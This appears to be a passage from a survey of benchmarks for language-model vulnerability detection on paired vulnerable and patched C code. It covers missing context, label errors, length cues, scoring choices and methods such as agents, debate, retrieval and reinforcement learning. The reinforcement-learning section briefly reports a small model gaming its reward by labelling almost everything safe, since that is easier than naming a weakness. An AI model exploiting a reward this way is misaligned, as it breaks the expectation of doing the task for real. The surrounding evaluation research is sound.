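A low pair score counts against a model only if the code it was shown has enough information to tell which version is vulnerable. The checked-caller example in the first section lacks that information, because whether `store_name` is dangerous depends on a function that the model never sees. If most pairs are like that, a better model would not score much higher.

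### Functions that nobody could judge alone

*Top Score on the Wrong Exam* provides the best evidence for this objection. Risse, Liu and Böhme first surveyed twelve leading conferences and journals. They started with more than 2,500 candidate papers published between 2020 and 2024 and kept the 81 that used machine learning to detect vulnerabilities. The detector judged single functions in 88% of these papers, and in 95% of those from 2024. Only 10 papers used whole files, programs, commits or repositories.

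They then drew 100 functions labelled vulnerable from each of three datasets, BigVul, Devign and DiverseVul. Two security researchers on the team independently read every function, along with the commit that changed it and any CVE report, and gave themselves 15 minutes per decision. They first decided whether the function was the source of a vulnerability. If it was, they decided whether a reader could tell this from the function alone. They agreed on 82% of the first decisions and 98% of the second, and settled the rest by discussion. The work took more than 150 hours.

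They judged 151 of the 300 functions to be the source of a vulnerability, and in all 151 the vulnerability depended on something outside the function. The counts below are totals across the three datasets.

| What the flaw depended on | Functions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Another function | 73 | An overflow that depends on what a search function can return |
| An argument | 64 | A division by an argument that may or may not be zero |
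| A global variable or macro | 9 | A buffer whose size depends on a compile-time setting |
| A type declaration | 3 | A multiplication that overflows only if a type is large enough |
| The execution environment | 2 | A flaw that needs certain conditions on the user's system |

The "safe" labels have a similar problem. The team took 90 functions labelled safe and tried to imagine a reasonable program around each one that would make it vulnerable. They succeeded for 82.

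Risse, Liu and Böhme trained a simple classifier to detect vulnerable functions from word counts alone, ignoring word order. Its F1 on BigVul was 86%, against 96% for the best published detector. On Devign its F1 was 62%, but flagging every function would score about 65%, so accuracy is better evidence there. The classifier's accuracy was 63%, against a published best of 68%. On DiverseVul its F1 was only 11%, against 48%. Word counts therefore explain much of the detectors' success on BigVul and Devign, but little of it on DiverseVul.

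### Cautious and trusting readers

None of the 151 sampled functions was decidable, so the true share of decidable functions is probably below 2%. Yet Grok 4.3 got 25% of the pooled pairs right and reversed the labels on only 4%. Correct answers may be guesses based on cues such as added checks, but *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* also uses a very strict standard, counting a flaw as undecidable if some surrounding program could make it harmless. A programmer reviewing the unchecked copy would probably ask for a length check without first reading every caller.

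We could relax the standard by assuming that an attacker controls every argument. The unchecked copy would then be vulnerable, the version with the early check would be safe, and the pair would be decidable. Many of the 64 flaws that depended on an argument would become decidable too. But judging by the 82 safe functions, this assumption would probably also make us label most ordinary code vulnerable, including many patched versions, which may have other arguments that nobody checks.

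A reader who distrusted the callers would therefore often flag both versions of a pair, while one who trusted them would often clear both. These are the two most common wrong outcomes in the independent tests. Cichoń and Dmitruk did not specify in their prompt whether to trust the callers, so some of the differences in flag rate between models may come from different assumptions about them.

Missing context excuses some errors better than others. Once the early check is in place, no caller can overflow the buffer, so a model that still reports that overflow has misread code it can see. Not seeing the callers excuses the model only if it reports some other flaw.

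### A flaw that depends on another file

CVE-2024-41010, a vulnerability in the Linux kernel's networking code, is a much harder case. The kernel attaches components called qdiscs to a network device to handle its packets, and keeps a record, `tcx_entry`, that a qdisc uses. When one qdisc replaces another, both need the record for a while. BaseALT's *bpf*, a copy of the fixing commit, includes this change to the function `ingress_init`:

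```c
tcx_miniq_set_active(entry, true);   /* before */
tcx_miniq_inc(entry);                /* after */
```

The old line marks the record as in use, which looks correct. The flaw is in a header file, where the field that stores the mark, `miniq_active`, can only be true or false, so it can't show that two qdiscs are using the record. The fix turns the field into a counter. The table follows one sequence of events from NVD's *CVE-2024-41010 Detail*.

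| What the kernel does | True-or-false field | Counter |
|---|---|---|
| Creates the first qdisc | true | 1 |
| Creates its replacement | true | 2 |
| Removes the first qdisc | false, so it frees the record | 1 |
| Removes the replacement | uses the freed record | 0, so it frees the record |

Using memory after freeing it is a common kind of vulnerability (CWE-416), but a model given only the function `ingress_init` has no way to detect it. If the model labels both the vulnerable and patched versions safe, its answer is reasonable, but a paired test would count it as a missed vulnerability.

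Zibaeirad and Vieira use this case to show why a detector needs code from several files. They say that the flaw becomes visible once the reader checks the type. The type is necessary but probably not sufficient, because the reader must also know that the kernel sets up the new qdisc before it removes the old one, and other functions determine that order.

Better labelling would not solve the problem. The NVD description names three of the functions that the commit changed, `ingress_destroy`, `clsact_init` and `clsact_destroy`. PrimeVul labels a function as vulnerable if the description names it, so it would label these three as vulnerable. Those labels would be defensible, but a reader could not infer them from any one function alone.

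Other missing context is easier to replace with general knowledge. *VULPO* (2025) describes CVE-2025-21982, in which a kernel function calls `devm_kasprintf()` and uses the result without checking whether it is null. Nothing in the calling function shows that it can be. The small model Qwen3-4B consistently called such code safe, but found the flaw when the prompt included the code of the called functions. An experienced kernel programmer might know without seeing that code that `devm_kasprintf()` returns null when memory runs out, so whether the function alone is enough to tell the pair apart depends partly on what the reader knows.

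### Supplying the missing code

In *Everything You Wanted to Know About LLM-based Vulnerability Detection*, Yue Li and colleagues argue that missing context is the main reason for low pair scores. In one of their examples, a variable that holds a length is too small for inputs above 64 KB, so the program reserves too little memory. The fix gives the variable a larger type. GPT-4o still flagged the repaired version, on the grounds that the helper `erealloc` might fail and return a null pointer. `erealloc` ends the program when it fails, but the prompt did not include that function's code.

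The CORRECT framework contains 2,000 pairs of vulnerable and patched code, and 13 models were tested on 400 of them. The framework supplied the functions that the code calls, up to two levels deep, along with macros, global variables and types, which added about 13,000 tokens on average. Given the function alone, most models were 50% to 55% accurate. In the full set-up, DeepSeek-R1 reached 67% accuracy and got 37% of pairs right, and the models flagged both versions as vulnerable in only about 10% of pairs.

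These gains can't all be due to context, because the full set-up also gave the models hints. The prompt described the suspected kind of weakness and marked the lines and parameters related to the known flaw. The scoring was also more forgiving, because a model that flagged the patched version for an unrelated reason could try again up to four times after being told to ignore that concern. The added code did not include callers. The team instead told the models which parameters to disregard, so the experiment doesn't test whether they could infer an argument's possible values from real callers.

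Even with this help, DeepSeek-R1 failed on 63% of pairs, and the best models found only about half of the vulnerabilities. The researchers also read 37 false alarms on patched code, all from cases where DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 disagreed. In 8, the model's explanation ignored the patch, and in the other 29 it identified the patch but called it insufficient. The researchers conclude that telling the versions apart is not the main difficulty. That is fair if it means detecting the change, but wrongly rejecting a working fix is also a failure to understand the code.

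### Failures that missing context cannot excuse

Missing context can't explain failures on code that contains everything needed to judge it. Some of the SecLLMHolmes programs seem to be like this, since its developers wrote many of them as short, complete examples. Cichoń and Dmitruk tested their seven main models on 33 pairs from the collection, and each model got only 2 to 8 right. The much older GPT-4 judged 43 of the 48 handwritten programs correctly when Ullah and colleagues told it which weakness to look for. Its five errors affected at most five of the 24 pairs, so it got at least 19 right. The two sets of programs overlap only in part, but the comparison suggests that the code usually contained enough information to tell the vulnerable version from the patched one.

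It also suggests that some of the failures come from asking an open-ended question. A model that can report any kind of vulnerability has more chances to flag something in the patched program, and some of those reports may be correct.

CWE-Trace provides further evidence that missing context does not explain the failures. Its reviewers kept only samples with enough context for an expert to identify the flaw, and models still did no better than chance, though most of them were small. Reading older models' explanations by hand leads to the same conclusion. Steenhoek and colleagues found a model reporting a missing null check that was three lines above, an error that the absence of callers or type definitions could not explain.

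Nobody seems to have measured how well people do on these pairs under the same conditions as the models. Cichoń and Dmitruk say that they did not. The annotators who checked PrimeVul's labels for Ding and colleagues could read both versions, the commit message, the CVE record and the developers' discussions. Risse, Liu and Böhme's readers also had the commit. Yue Li and colleagues state that even experts can't judge such code reliably without context. This is plausible, but they did not test any experts.

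No one appears to have isolated a subset of a standard pair benchmark in which people can tell vulnerable code from patched code by reading the functions alone. CWE-Trace comes closest, but its reviewers already knew which code was vulnerable when they judged the context sufficient.

A pair-correct rate is hard to interpret without knowing what share of the pairs are decidable. Suppose that Grok 4.3 got its 25% of pairs right by reasoning and that it could do so only on decidable pairs. If all pairs are decidable, it solved a quarter of them. If half are decidable, it solved half of those. If only a quarter are decidable, it solved all of those, and a better model could not score higher.

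### Unrelated edits, second flaws and public data

Some pairs have the wrong labels because the commit did not fix a flaw in the function. In the sample from *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, 146 functions labelled vulnerable were not the source of a vulnerability. For 41 of them, the commit did not fix a vulnerability. Another 71 changed only to work with the real fix, and 34 changed for unrelated reasons.

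The "safe" label on the patched version is harder to check than the "vulnerable" label on the original. As Risse, Liu and Böhme point out, an input that triggers a flaw proves that the flaw exists, but nothing comparable proves that a program has none. If a share *u* of patched versions contains a second real flaw, a perfect detector can get at most 1 − *u* of the pairs right. Apparently no one has published an estimate of *u* for any pair benchmark.

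Models may also have seen many of the public pairs in training, but that should raise their scores, so it is a poor explanation for low ones. On CWE-Trace, the eight untuned models Zibaeirad and Vieira tested averaged 44.3% accuracy on flaws from before 2025 and 44.7% on flaws from 2025, counting refusals to decide as errors. Lu and Lagaisse also found low pair scores on recent flaws. Contamination will be a greater concern if a future model scores well on old pairs.

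### Length

In the pooled set, the vulnerable version is usually the shorter one, so length alone is enough to rank most pairs correctly. Cichoń and Dmitruk report that calling the shorter version vulnerable is 91% accurate in their main text and 87.5% in an appendix. The second figure fits their count of 125 pairs out of 1,000 in which the vulnerable version is longer. Both figures exceed the accuracy of every probe they trained on model activations.

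Their word-frequency classifier ranked 64% of pairs correctly when the two versions differed in length by less than 5%, and 85% when they differed by 5% to 20%. The length difference may explain this gap, but larger changes also leave more new words to detect.

When a detector judges each version without seeing the other, relying on length can lower its score on pairs, even though it helps on single functions. Training on PrimeVul might encourage a detector to flag long functions. Such a detector would give both versions the same answer in most pairs. When its length threshold fell between the two versions, it would usually label both incorrectly, because the patched version is usually longer.

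### Reading the verdict and limiting the answer

A model can also lose points because of how researchers run the test. It may give the right answer in a format the scoring program can't parse, or run out of tokens before it answers. Cichoń and Dmitruk checked for both.

| What they changed | Tested on | Change in pair-correct rate |
|---|---|---|
| A judge model reads the verdict instead of a fixed program | 68 models | Median +0.001, range −0.11 to +0.17 |
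| Output limit of 32,768 tokens instead of 1,024 | GPT-5.2, 90 pairs | +0.022 (95% interval −0.022 to +0.067) |
| Commercial interface instead of their own servers | Qwen3-8B, 1,000 pairs | +0.008 (95% interval −0.021 to +0.038) |

For the first check, three open models acted as judges, each reading the full answers and deciding what they concluded. This made almost no difference for most models, but it raised the pair-correct rate of a version of gpt-oss-20b with its refusals removed from 0.6% to between 16% and 18%. That model had written "vulnerable" on the verdict line for nearly every function, even when its analysis suggested the function was not vulnerable. One of the judges also misread some of GPT-5.2's "not vulnerable" answers as "vulnerable", which lowered GPT-5.2's rate from 11.1% to 6.4%.

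The result for the output limit is less certain. With 1,024 tokens, the limit in PrimeVul's released configuration, GPT-5.2 gave no verdict in 19.3% of its answers across the six sets. Yet on the 90 pairs in the comparison, raising the limit increased the number correct only from 6 to 8. The interval for this change includes both a small loss and a doubling of the score. GPT-5.2 still scored low with the higher limit, but 90 pairs are too few to conclude that the limit has no effect.

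The choice of metric matters far more. Reporting F1 instead of the pair-correct rate raises the score by 0.29 to 0.59 for the same answers. The prompt can matter too, as Ceka and colleagues' rewritten harness for Claude Opus 5 showed, so a model that scores low under one prompt may score higher under another.

### Labels checked by running the program

Running the program can replace some of the guesswork in labels taken from commits. *ARVO* (Mei, Del Castillo and colleagues, 2026) builds a dataset this way from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that runs more than 1,000 open-source projects on automatically generated inputs and records each crash with an input that triggers it.

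For each record, ARVO rebuilds the program as it was when the crash occurred, including the matching versions of the other software it needs, and checks that the triggering input crashes it. It then rebuilds the version that OSS-Fuzz recorded as fixed and checks that the same input no longer causes a crash. ARVO leaves out any case that fails either check. The dataset contains 6,138 vulnerabilities from 311 projects.

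ARVO also has to find the commit that fixed the flaw. OSS-Fuzz usually checks for fixes once a day, so many commits may have been made since the last check. In one case from the image-processing program ImageMagick, OSS-Fuzz confirmed the fix at a commit that had only updated the changelog. The real fix was among 14 commits affecting 83 files. ARVO tests a commit near the middle of the range, keeps the half in which the crash disappears, and repeats until one commit remains.

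The rebuilds exposed serious errors in the original records. OSS-Fuzz had credited one overflow fix to a commit that only edited a README file. The actual fix, made nearly two years later, corrected a wrong size passed to `memcpy`. Mei and colleagues also found more than 300 supposedly fixed crashes that still occurred in the latest version of the program.

The absence of a crash does not prove that the flaw is gone, because a change to the test program or compiler settings can keep the input from reaching the faulty code. Mei and colleagues checked 300 of ARVO's fixes by hand and estimated that 89.4% were correct. Most of the errors were changes that suppressed the crash but left the flaw in place. The sample came from cases that another dataset also covered, which involve fewer outside components than ARVO's average, so the figure may be too high for the whole dataset.

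Execution solves part of the context problem. A crash proves that some input reaches the faulty code with harmful values, which a reader of `store_name` alone can't know. But the crash doesn't make the function easier to judge, because the model still doesn't see the input or the callers. A crash also doesn't show which function contains the flaw. Only 54% of ARVO's fixes changed a function that was running, or waiting for another to return, when the program crashed.

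The method also excludes many vulnerabilities, including those that cause no crash, such as a missing permission check, and those that depend on rare timing. Cichoń and Dmitruk pooled 1,000 pairs, half of which have labels checked by execution, but they do not report separate scores for that half. Comparing scores for the two halves would show whether wrong labels lower the results.

### Designing a sound test

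A better test would state an assumption about the calling code. The model could be told to treat every argument as hostile unless the function checks it, or be given the real callers and asked whether anyone can attack this program. The labels must follow the same assumption. For flaws like CVE-2024-41010, the test would have to include the type definition and the code that replaces one qdisc with another. Running the same pairs with and without this material, and leaving out the hints that CORRECT supplied, would measure the effect of context.

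Experts could then find out which pairs are decidable. They should see exactly what the model sees, with no commit message, and no expert should judge both versions of the same pair. Suppose that three experts judge each version and the researchers keep a pair only if all six answers are right. If the experts were guessing on an undecidable pair, it would pass with probability

$$\left(\tfrac12\right)^6=\tfrac1{64}\approx 1.6\%$$

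Experts can also guess from cues such as an added check, so they should have to identify the flaw in the vulnerable version and explain why the patched version doesn't have it. Their accuracy on the full sample would give the missing human baseline. A baseline for the decidable pairs alone would need a second group of experts, because those pairs are by definition the ones the first group got right.

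Researchers should label the code by running a triggering input before and after the fix, then have a person check that the fix removes the flaw. ARVO sometimes has several inputs for the same fix, which makes the check stronger. Because patched code may contain a second flaw, researchers could ask the model about the known weakness by name, or ask an open question and check the reason for every flag on a patched version. The first method makes the task easier and the second needs a reliable judge, so reporting both would be useful.

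Benchmarks need to balance pairs by how the fix changes the code's length. A test could include equal numbers of fixes that add code, remove code and leave the length nearly unchanged, and score each group separately. Fixes that remove code are scarce, but about 700 would be available if the 12.5% rate holds across all 5,705 pooled pairs. Handwritten pairs such as the early check and the late check would also help.

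Fresh data matters most for strong models. The test should use fixes published after each model's training data ends, and researchers should keep adding new ones. A side-by-side test should also randomise the order of the two versions or, better, show each pair in both orders. It should include some pairs in which both versions have the same correct label.

For ordinary vulnerable-patched pairs, the results should include all four outcomes, the number of unreadable answers, and the net score with an interval. Let *C* be the pair-correct rate, *R* the reversed rate and *n* the number of pairs. A pair adds 1 to the total if it is correct, subtracts 1 if it is reversed and otherwise adds nothing, so the standard error of the net score is

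$$\sqrt{\frac{C+R-(C-R)^2}{n}}$$

At Grok 4.3's rates on the pooled set, the 95% interval is about ±7 points with 200 pairs and ±3 points with 1,000. Cichoń and Dmitruk recommend ranking one model above another only if the interval for the difference between them on the same pairs excludes zero.

The experts' time would be the main expense. If each judgement took 15 minutes, screening 1,000 pairs with three experts per version would take 1,500 hours. Getting 1,000 decidable pairs would take longer, depending on how many failed the screening. Screening 300 pairs would take 450 hours, but even if all of them passed, the interval would extend nearly 6 points on each side. That is too wide to separate most current models, though 300 pairs would be enough for a first estimate of how many pairs people can decide.

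## Methods meant to make models reason about the change

Researchers have tried to raise pair scores by giving models more of the surrounding code, lessons from past vulnerabilities, or facts from program analysis. Others have had several copies of a model debate the code, or have trained a model with rewards for good explanations.

A method can raise the pair-correct rate without improving the model's reasoning. The extra input may make the question easier, or the flag rate may move closer to one half, which can raise the pair-correct rate without raising the net score. The studies used different pairs, models and scoring rules, so scores can be compared only within a study.

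### Callers and callees on request

*Benchmarking LLMs and LLM-based Agents in Practical Vulnerability Detection for Code Repositories* introduced JitVul, which contains 879 pairs of vulnerable and patched functions from PrimeVul. Each pair has its own CVE, and together they cover 91 types of weakness. Yildiz and colleagues linked every function to a snapshot of its repository. For the patched version, they used the commit that fixed the flaw. For the vulnerable version, they used the most recent earlier commit that changed the function.

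They tested GPT-4o in three set-ups. In the first, the prompt contained only the function. In the second, it also contained the five callers and callees (functions that the function calls) whose text was most similar to the function's. In the third, GPT-4o was an agent that could list callers and callees and fetch any function's code, alternating between reasoning and lookups until it reached a verdict. In the first section's example with the checked caller, such an agent could find `handle` and see that it limits `len` to 24.

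The table shows the share of pairs that GPT-4o got right.

| Prompt | Function only | Five callers and callees added | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 1.02% | 1.03% | 17.63% |
| Step by step | 15.02% | 18.66% | 19.13% |
| Worked examples | 4.44% | 2.39% | 18.91% |
| Both | 17.63% | 18.79% | 18.89% |

With the plain question and only the function, GPT-4o got almost no pairs right, yet its F1 was 65.96%, the highest of all twelve combinations. Both results come from flagging nearly everything. The net score *N* can't exceed the pair-correct rate, so the earlier formula for F1 on pairs gives a lower limit for the flag rate *p*:

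$$p\ \ge\ \frac{0.6596-0.0102}{2\,(1-0.6596)}\approx 0.95$$

The agent raised the pair-correct rate to 17.63% with the same question, and Yildiz and colleagues conclude that looking up callers and callees helps the model tell the versions apart. Their precision figures suggest a less favourable explanation. They put precision at around 50% for all methods, and on a set of pairs

$$\text{precision}=\frac12+\frac{N}{4p}$$

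If the agent's precision was exactly 50%, its net score was zero, and its F1 of 57.77% implies it flagged about 68% of functions. A fixed-rate detector with that flag rate would get 22% of pairs right, more than the agent did. If the precision was 53%, the net score was about 0.07. The agent may therefore have been somewhat able to recognise the patch, but most of the rise from 1% could come from flagging less code.

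Prompting alone helped GPT-4o nearly as much as lookups did. When Yildiz and colleagues added worked examples and an instruction to reason step by step, GPT-4o got 17.63% of pairs right without any lookups. The best agent scored only 1.5 points higher, a difference of about 13 pairs. Lookups seemed to help the smaller GPT-4o mini more, as its best result rose from 11.76% to 20.17% with them.

The two snapshots may be years apart, so their callers and callees can differ in ways unrelated to the patch. With the plain question, the GPT-4o mini agent made an average of 5.85 lookups for vulnerable versions and 1.79 for patched ones. Yildiz and colleagues interpret this as a sign of inconsistent analysis, but the agent may also have been reacting to differences between the snapshots. Using the commit just before the fix would remove most of those differences.

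### A debate between agents

Widyasari, Ang and colleagues (2025), in *Let the Trial Begin*, modelled vulnerability detection on a court case. Their system, VulTrial, gives one language model four roles. A security researcher lists possible flaws, the code's author disputes or concedes each one, a moderator summarises both sides, and a review board decides. VulTrial flags the function only if the board finds at least one valid, severe flaw that needs an immediate fix.

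The agents receive only the function and each other's messages, so extra information about the program can't explain any improvement. Widyasari and colleagues compared VulTrial with a single model reasoning step by step on PrimeVul's 435 test pairs. The last two columns are calculated from their results.

| Model and method | Pair-correct | Both-flagged | Both-cleared | Reversed | Net score | Flag rate |
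|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, alone | 6.2% | 4.8% | 83.5% | 5.5% | 0.007 | 11% |
| GPT-3.5, VulTrial | 15.6% | 9.2% | 60.9% | 14.3% | 0.014 | 24% |
| GPT-4o, alone | 9.2% | 9.9% | 74.3% | 6.7% | 0.025 | 18% |
| GPT-4o, VulTrial | 18.6% | 41.2% | 28.7% | 11.5% | 0.071 | 56% |
| GPT-4o, VulTrial with a tuned moderator | 22.1% | 35.4% | 30.8% | 11.7% | 0.104 | 52% |

For GPT-3.5, the debate raised the pair-correct rate by 9.4 points and the reversed rate by 8.8, so nearly all of the gain came from flagging more code as vulnerable. For GPT-4o, about half of the gain remains after subtracting the extra reversed pairs. Widyasari and colleagues describe that result as a 102% improvement, but accuracy rose only from 51.3% to 53.6%. With 435 pairs, the 95% interval around VulTrial's net score is about ±5 points, so even this gain may be partly due to chance.

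Tuning a single agent can easily shift how often the system flags code as vulnerable. Widyasari and colleagues fine-tuned each role separately on GPT-4o's own correct answers for 50 pairs. Before tuning, the author agent conceded about two flaws for every one it disputed. After tuning, it disputed four for every one it conceded, and the share of pairs in which neither version was flagged rose from 29% to 72%. Tuning the moderator worked best, shortening its summaries and raising the net score by about three points.

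With the tuned moderator, more rounds of debate made the results worse. The pair-correct rate fell from 22.1% after one round to 18.6% after three, while the both-flagged rate rose from 35.4% to 44.6%. The author agent became more likely to concede with each round.

Widyasari and colleagues also removed agents one or two at a time and concluded that all four are necessary. Without the author agent, the both-flagged rate rose to 64%, which supports their conclusion for that role. The evidence for the moderator is doubtful because all four outcome rates reported for the version without it match those reported for a version with three tuned agents to two decimal places. One set is probably a copying error.

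### Lessons from past vulnerabilities

A security reviewer knows many rules that the code doesn't state. For example, a program that opens an encrypted connection must check that the server's certificate matches the server's name. A function that skips this check can look complete because it connects and receives a valid certificate.

*VulInstruct* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tried to supply such rules. In this system, a language model reads 1,338 older pairs of vulnerable and patched code and writes down the safe behaviour that each fix restored. The system also searches 173,070 CVE records for flaws in the same project or similar software. For each new function, it retrieves up to ten items from each collection and keeps those a model rates as relevant. It then turns the CVE records it kept into further rules and gives everything to the detector. In one case, a rule from a 2013 flaw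 in the messaging library libgadu helped the system find the same missing certificate check in the web filter e2guardian.

Zhu and colleagues took precautions against leaks. The older pairs all predate PrimeVul's test set, and the system can use a CVE record only if its publication date and number are both earlier than those of the record under test. The system therefore supplies new information without revealing the patch it is tested on.

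DeepSeek-V3 was tested on 419 PrimeVul pairs. The scoring was stricter than usual because the model had to label both versions correctly and also give the right cause for the vulnerability. GPT-5 judged the explanations.

| Method, with DeepSeek-V3 | Pair-correct | Net score |
|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step prompt | 3.9% | 0.014 |
| Vul-RAG | 2.5% | 0.010 |
| VulTrial | 6.6% | 0.027 |
| GPTLens, in which one agent lists flaws and another scores them | 13.0% | 0.027 |
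| VulInstruct | 17.2% | 0.074 |

Vul-RAG, a system from 2024, also uses past flaws. It finds vulnerable functions with a similar purpose to the one being checked and gives the model the causes and fixes of their flaws. In this test, it identified only 3.4% of the vulnerabilities. On SVEN, the hand-checked dataset, it got 15.5% of pairs right and reversed the labels on 17.1%. Zhu and colleagues reran Vul-RAG with a model of their choice, so its developers might get better results.

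VulInstruct raised the share of vulnerabilities that DeepSeek-V3 identified from 12% to 38%. But judging by the precision and recall, false alarms on patched code also rose, from about 12% to 30%. Some of the increase in the pair-correct rate therefore comes from the model reporting more flaws in both versions. The rest, about six points in net score, is only slightly more than chance could easily produce.

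The way the system presented the knowledge seemed to matter too. When Zhu and colleagues supplied the retrieved CVE descriptions without first turning them into rules, the net score fell to −0.009. The raw descriptions may contain too many details specific to other programs.

The reported gains for other models contain errors. DeepSeek-R1's net score reportedly rose from 0.044 to 0.137 with VulInstruct, but its accuracy without VulInstruct was 53.7%, which corresponds to a net score of 0.074. Zhu and colleagues also counted 33 more detections and 11 more false alarms with VulInstruct, which would be a gain of about five points on 419 pairs, not nine. For Claude Sonnet 4, they report a pair-correct rate of 6.9% and a net score of 0.073, but the net score can't exceed the pair-correct rate.

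Most of R1's extra false alarms occurred when it correctly found the flaw in the vulnerable version but did not detect that the patch had removed it. This was most common in specialised code, such as image decoders. The rules helped R1 more with recognising dangerous operations than with judging whether a fix worked.

### A contract written from the patch

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Security Is Relative*, report a much higher score for their system, Phoenix. It got 275 of 427 PrimeVul pairs right, or 64.4%, using open models with only 9 to 14 billion parameters. The test set has 435 pairs, but eight were excluded because of formatting errors.

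Phoenix writes a behavioural contract for each vulnerability, a short statement of what the code must do to be safe. It uses Gherkin, a format for describing software tests in ordinary language. A contract for the early check in the first section might look like this:

```gherkin
Scenario: The input is longer than the buffer
  Given a length n greater than 24
  When the program calls store_name
  Then store_name returns without copying
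```

The system works in three stages.

| Stage | What it receives | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Slicer | Both versions, the CVE description and the commit message | A short extract of each version around the patch |
| Contract writer | Both extracts, the CVE description and the commit message | A contract that the patched version meets and the vulnerable one breaks |
| Judge | One extract and the contract | A verdict on that version |

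Suppose Phoenix receives the unchecked copy and the early check. The slicer compares them and finds the added `if`. The contract writer turns that line into the scenario above. When the judge receives the unchecked copy, it only has to detect that nothing stops a long input, because the contract already specifies that the length matters.

The contract therefore leaks information from both the patch and the CVE description into the test. Even the baseline without a contract, which got 19.9% of pairs right, had some help, because its extracts were cut around the changed lines.

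Wang and Huang deny that this is data leakage. They argue that the paired test is standard, that the judge never sees the other version, and that a human auditor might also study a patch to learn what the code should have done. But other teams normally use the pairing only to score the answers, and an auditor who has already read the patch isn't looking for an unknown flaw. The 64.4% measures how well a small model can check code against a description of the fix, which is a different task from detection. Such a check might still be useful for finding out whether another copy of a program contains a known fix.

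Adding the contract raised the share of vulnerable versions flagged from 44% to 86%, while the share of patched versions flagged fell from about 30% to 23%. The net score was about 0.63, so a change in how often the judge flags code can't explain the result. These error rates are what we would expect from a judge that has been told what to look for. The gain comes from information that a real detector would not have.

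Phoenix still failed on more than a third of the pairs. For 44 of the 60 vulnerable functions it missed, the judge reported with high confidence that the code met the contract. Wang and Huang attribute about 25 misses to incomplete contracts and about 15 to the judge accepting a boundary check without testing whether it worked. In one PHP function, a loop continues while an unsigned number is at least zero, which is always true. The judge accepted this comparison as a safeguard.

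Some of Phoenix's false alarms were probably correct. Wang and Huang found security concerns in 17 of the 97 patched functions that it flagged. One patch to the media program GPAC enlarged a buffer, then copied its contents back to another buffer without checking the size. If all 17 are real, at least 4% of the patched versions in this test are unsafe.

They also found nearly identical code with opposite labels. One function from the programming language mruby appears in PrimeVul as the repaired version for one CVE and as the vulnerable version for another. No detector can label both correctly if it is asked only whether the code is vulnerable. Telling the detector which flaw to look for would solve this problem without revealing the fix.

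A fairer test would take each contract from a source that predates the patch, such as the project's own tests or documentation. Wang and Huang suggest using such sources in practice, but they tested only contracts that Phoenix generated from the pairs of vulnerable and patched code. Repeating their experiment with the same design would therefore still leak information about the patch into the contracts.

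### Rewards for the right explanation

Reinforcement learning changes the model instead of its input. For each function, the model writes several answers and a judge scores them. Training then makes the answers that scored above the group's average more likely. The choice of reward matters because the model learns whatever earns a high score.

In *From SFT to RL*, Li and colleagues first rewarded Qwen3-4B for correct labels, which left it worse than before this stage of training. When they rewarded it for naming the right type of weakness, it learned to label almost everything safe, since that is much easier than identifying a weakness.

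A correct label from Qwen3-4B is a poor sign of correct reasoning. Li and colleagues examined 138 vulnerable functions that the model had labelled correctly. It named the right weakness type in only 16 cases, and in 9 of those its explanation had nothing to do with the real flaw. Including the few cases where it named the wrong type but identified the right cause, about 15 of the 138 explanations were sound. Rewarding the model for correct labels would have reinforced mistaken reasoning about nine times out of ten.

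Rewards for the explanation worked better. *VULPO*, by largely the same team, uses a judge model that can see the CVE description and the patch. It combines three scores:

$$R=0.4\,r_{\text{finding}}+0.2\,r_{\text{place}}+0.4\,r_{\text{cause}}$$

The first score is 1 if the model correctly reports whether the known flaw is present and −1 if it doesn't. The other two range from 0 to 1 and count only if the first is positive. A model that finds the overflow in the unchecked copy, points to `memcpy` and names `n` as the cause would receive an overall score of 1. If it named `id` instead but the judge accepted the rest, it would receive 0.6. If it missed the overflow, it would receive −0.4.

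The judge is given the patch during training and scoring, but the model never is. In training and testing, the model receives each function along with code the function depends on, such as callees and type definitions. The two papers report the same baseline results on what appears to be the same set of 985 pairs. As in Zhu and colleagues' test, the model must identify the known flaw in the vulnerable version. The figures are averages over eight answers per function.

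| Model | Pair-correct | Both-flagged | Both-cleared | Reversed | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained for this task | 7.5% | 1.2% | 87.6% | 3.8% | 0.037 |
| After imitating sound explanations | 15.0% | 2.4% | 79.7% | 3.0% | 0.120 |
| After rewards, *From SFT to RL* | 21.1% | 4.9% | 68.9% | 5.1% | 0.160 |
| After rewards, VULPO | 22.6% | 5.4% | 65.8% | 6.2% | 0.164 |
| DeepSeek-R1, the source of the explanations | 21.6% | 3.5% | 69.4% | 5.6% | 0.159 |
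| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 22.5% | 3.6% | 72.0% | 2.0% | 0.206 |

Here, "flagged" means the model reported the known flaw. The small model improved at this with no more information than before. Its net score rose by about 12 points, two thirds from imitation and the rest from rewards. The model also reported the flaw more often in patched code, but this accounts for only a small part of the gain. This improvement is the clearest evidence of better reasoning among the methods tested with a fixed input.

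VULPO has a slightly higher pair-correct rate than the far larger DeepSeek-V3.1, but a lower net score because it reverses three times as many pairs. VULPO's training gives extra weight to vulnerable functions, which makes the model more likely to report flaws. Without this and similar weighting for difficult functions, its pair-correct rate was 19.9%.

Li and colleagues checked whether the gain depended on their choice of judge. A different judge model gave a pair-correct rate of 20.9%, close to the 21.1% from the original judge. People reviewed 400 of the original judge's decisions and found one error. Putting both versions of a function in the same training batch, which might have helped the model learn what changed, made almost no difference (18.9%, compared with 18.8% for random batches).

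Cichoń and Dmitruk's results, described earlier, suggest the opposite. They tested what appears to be the released version of the model from *From SFT to RL*. With their prompt, it flagged nearly every function as vulnerable and got far fewer pairs right than the original Qwen3-4B.

The scoring rules could explain much of this conflict. In Li and colleagues' evaluation, a model that reports a different flaw in a patched function still counts as correct, because nobody knows whether that flaw exists. VULPO's reward works the same way, so training does little to teach a model to call patched code safe. Cichoń and Dmitruk counted every such report as a false alarm. Their prompt also left out the surrounding code, which the model had been given in training. The training may have made the model better at naming known flaws while making its overall verdict almost useless.

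### Facts about control flow and data dependence

A program analyser can determine some of the facts that models get wrong, such as whether every path to a risky operation passes through a check and which values reach that operation. If each check rejects lengths above 24, three facts are enough to tell which variants of `store_name` are vulnerable.

| Variant | The check runs before the copy | The check limits `n` | Largest `n` that callers can pass | Overflow possible |
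|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchecked copy | no check | no check | no limit | yes |
| Early check | yes | yes | no limit | no |
| Late check | no | yes | no limit | yes |
| Wrong-variable check | yes | no | no limit | yes |
| Checked caller | no check | no check | 24 | no |

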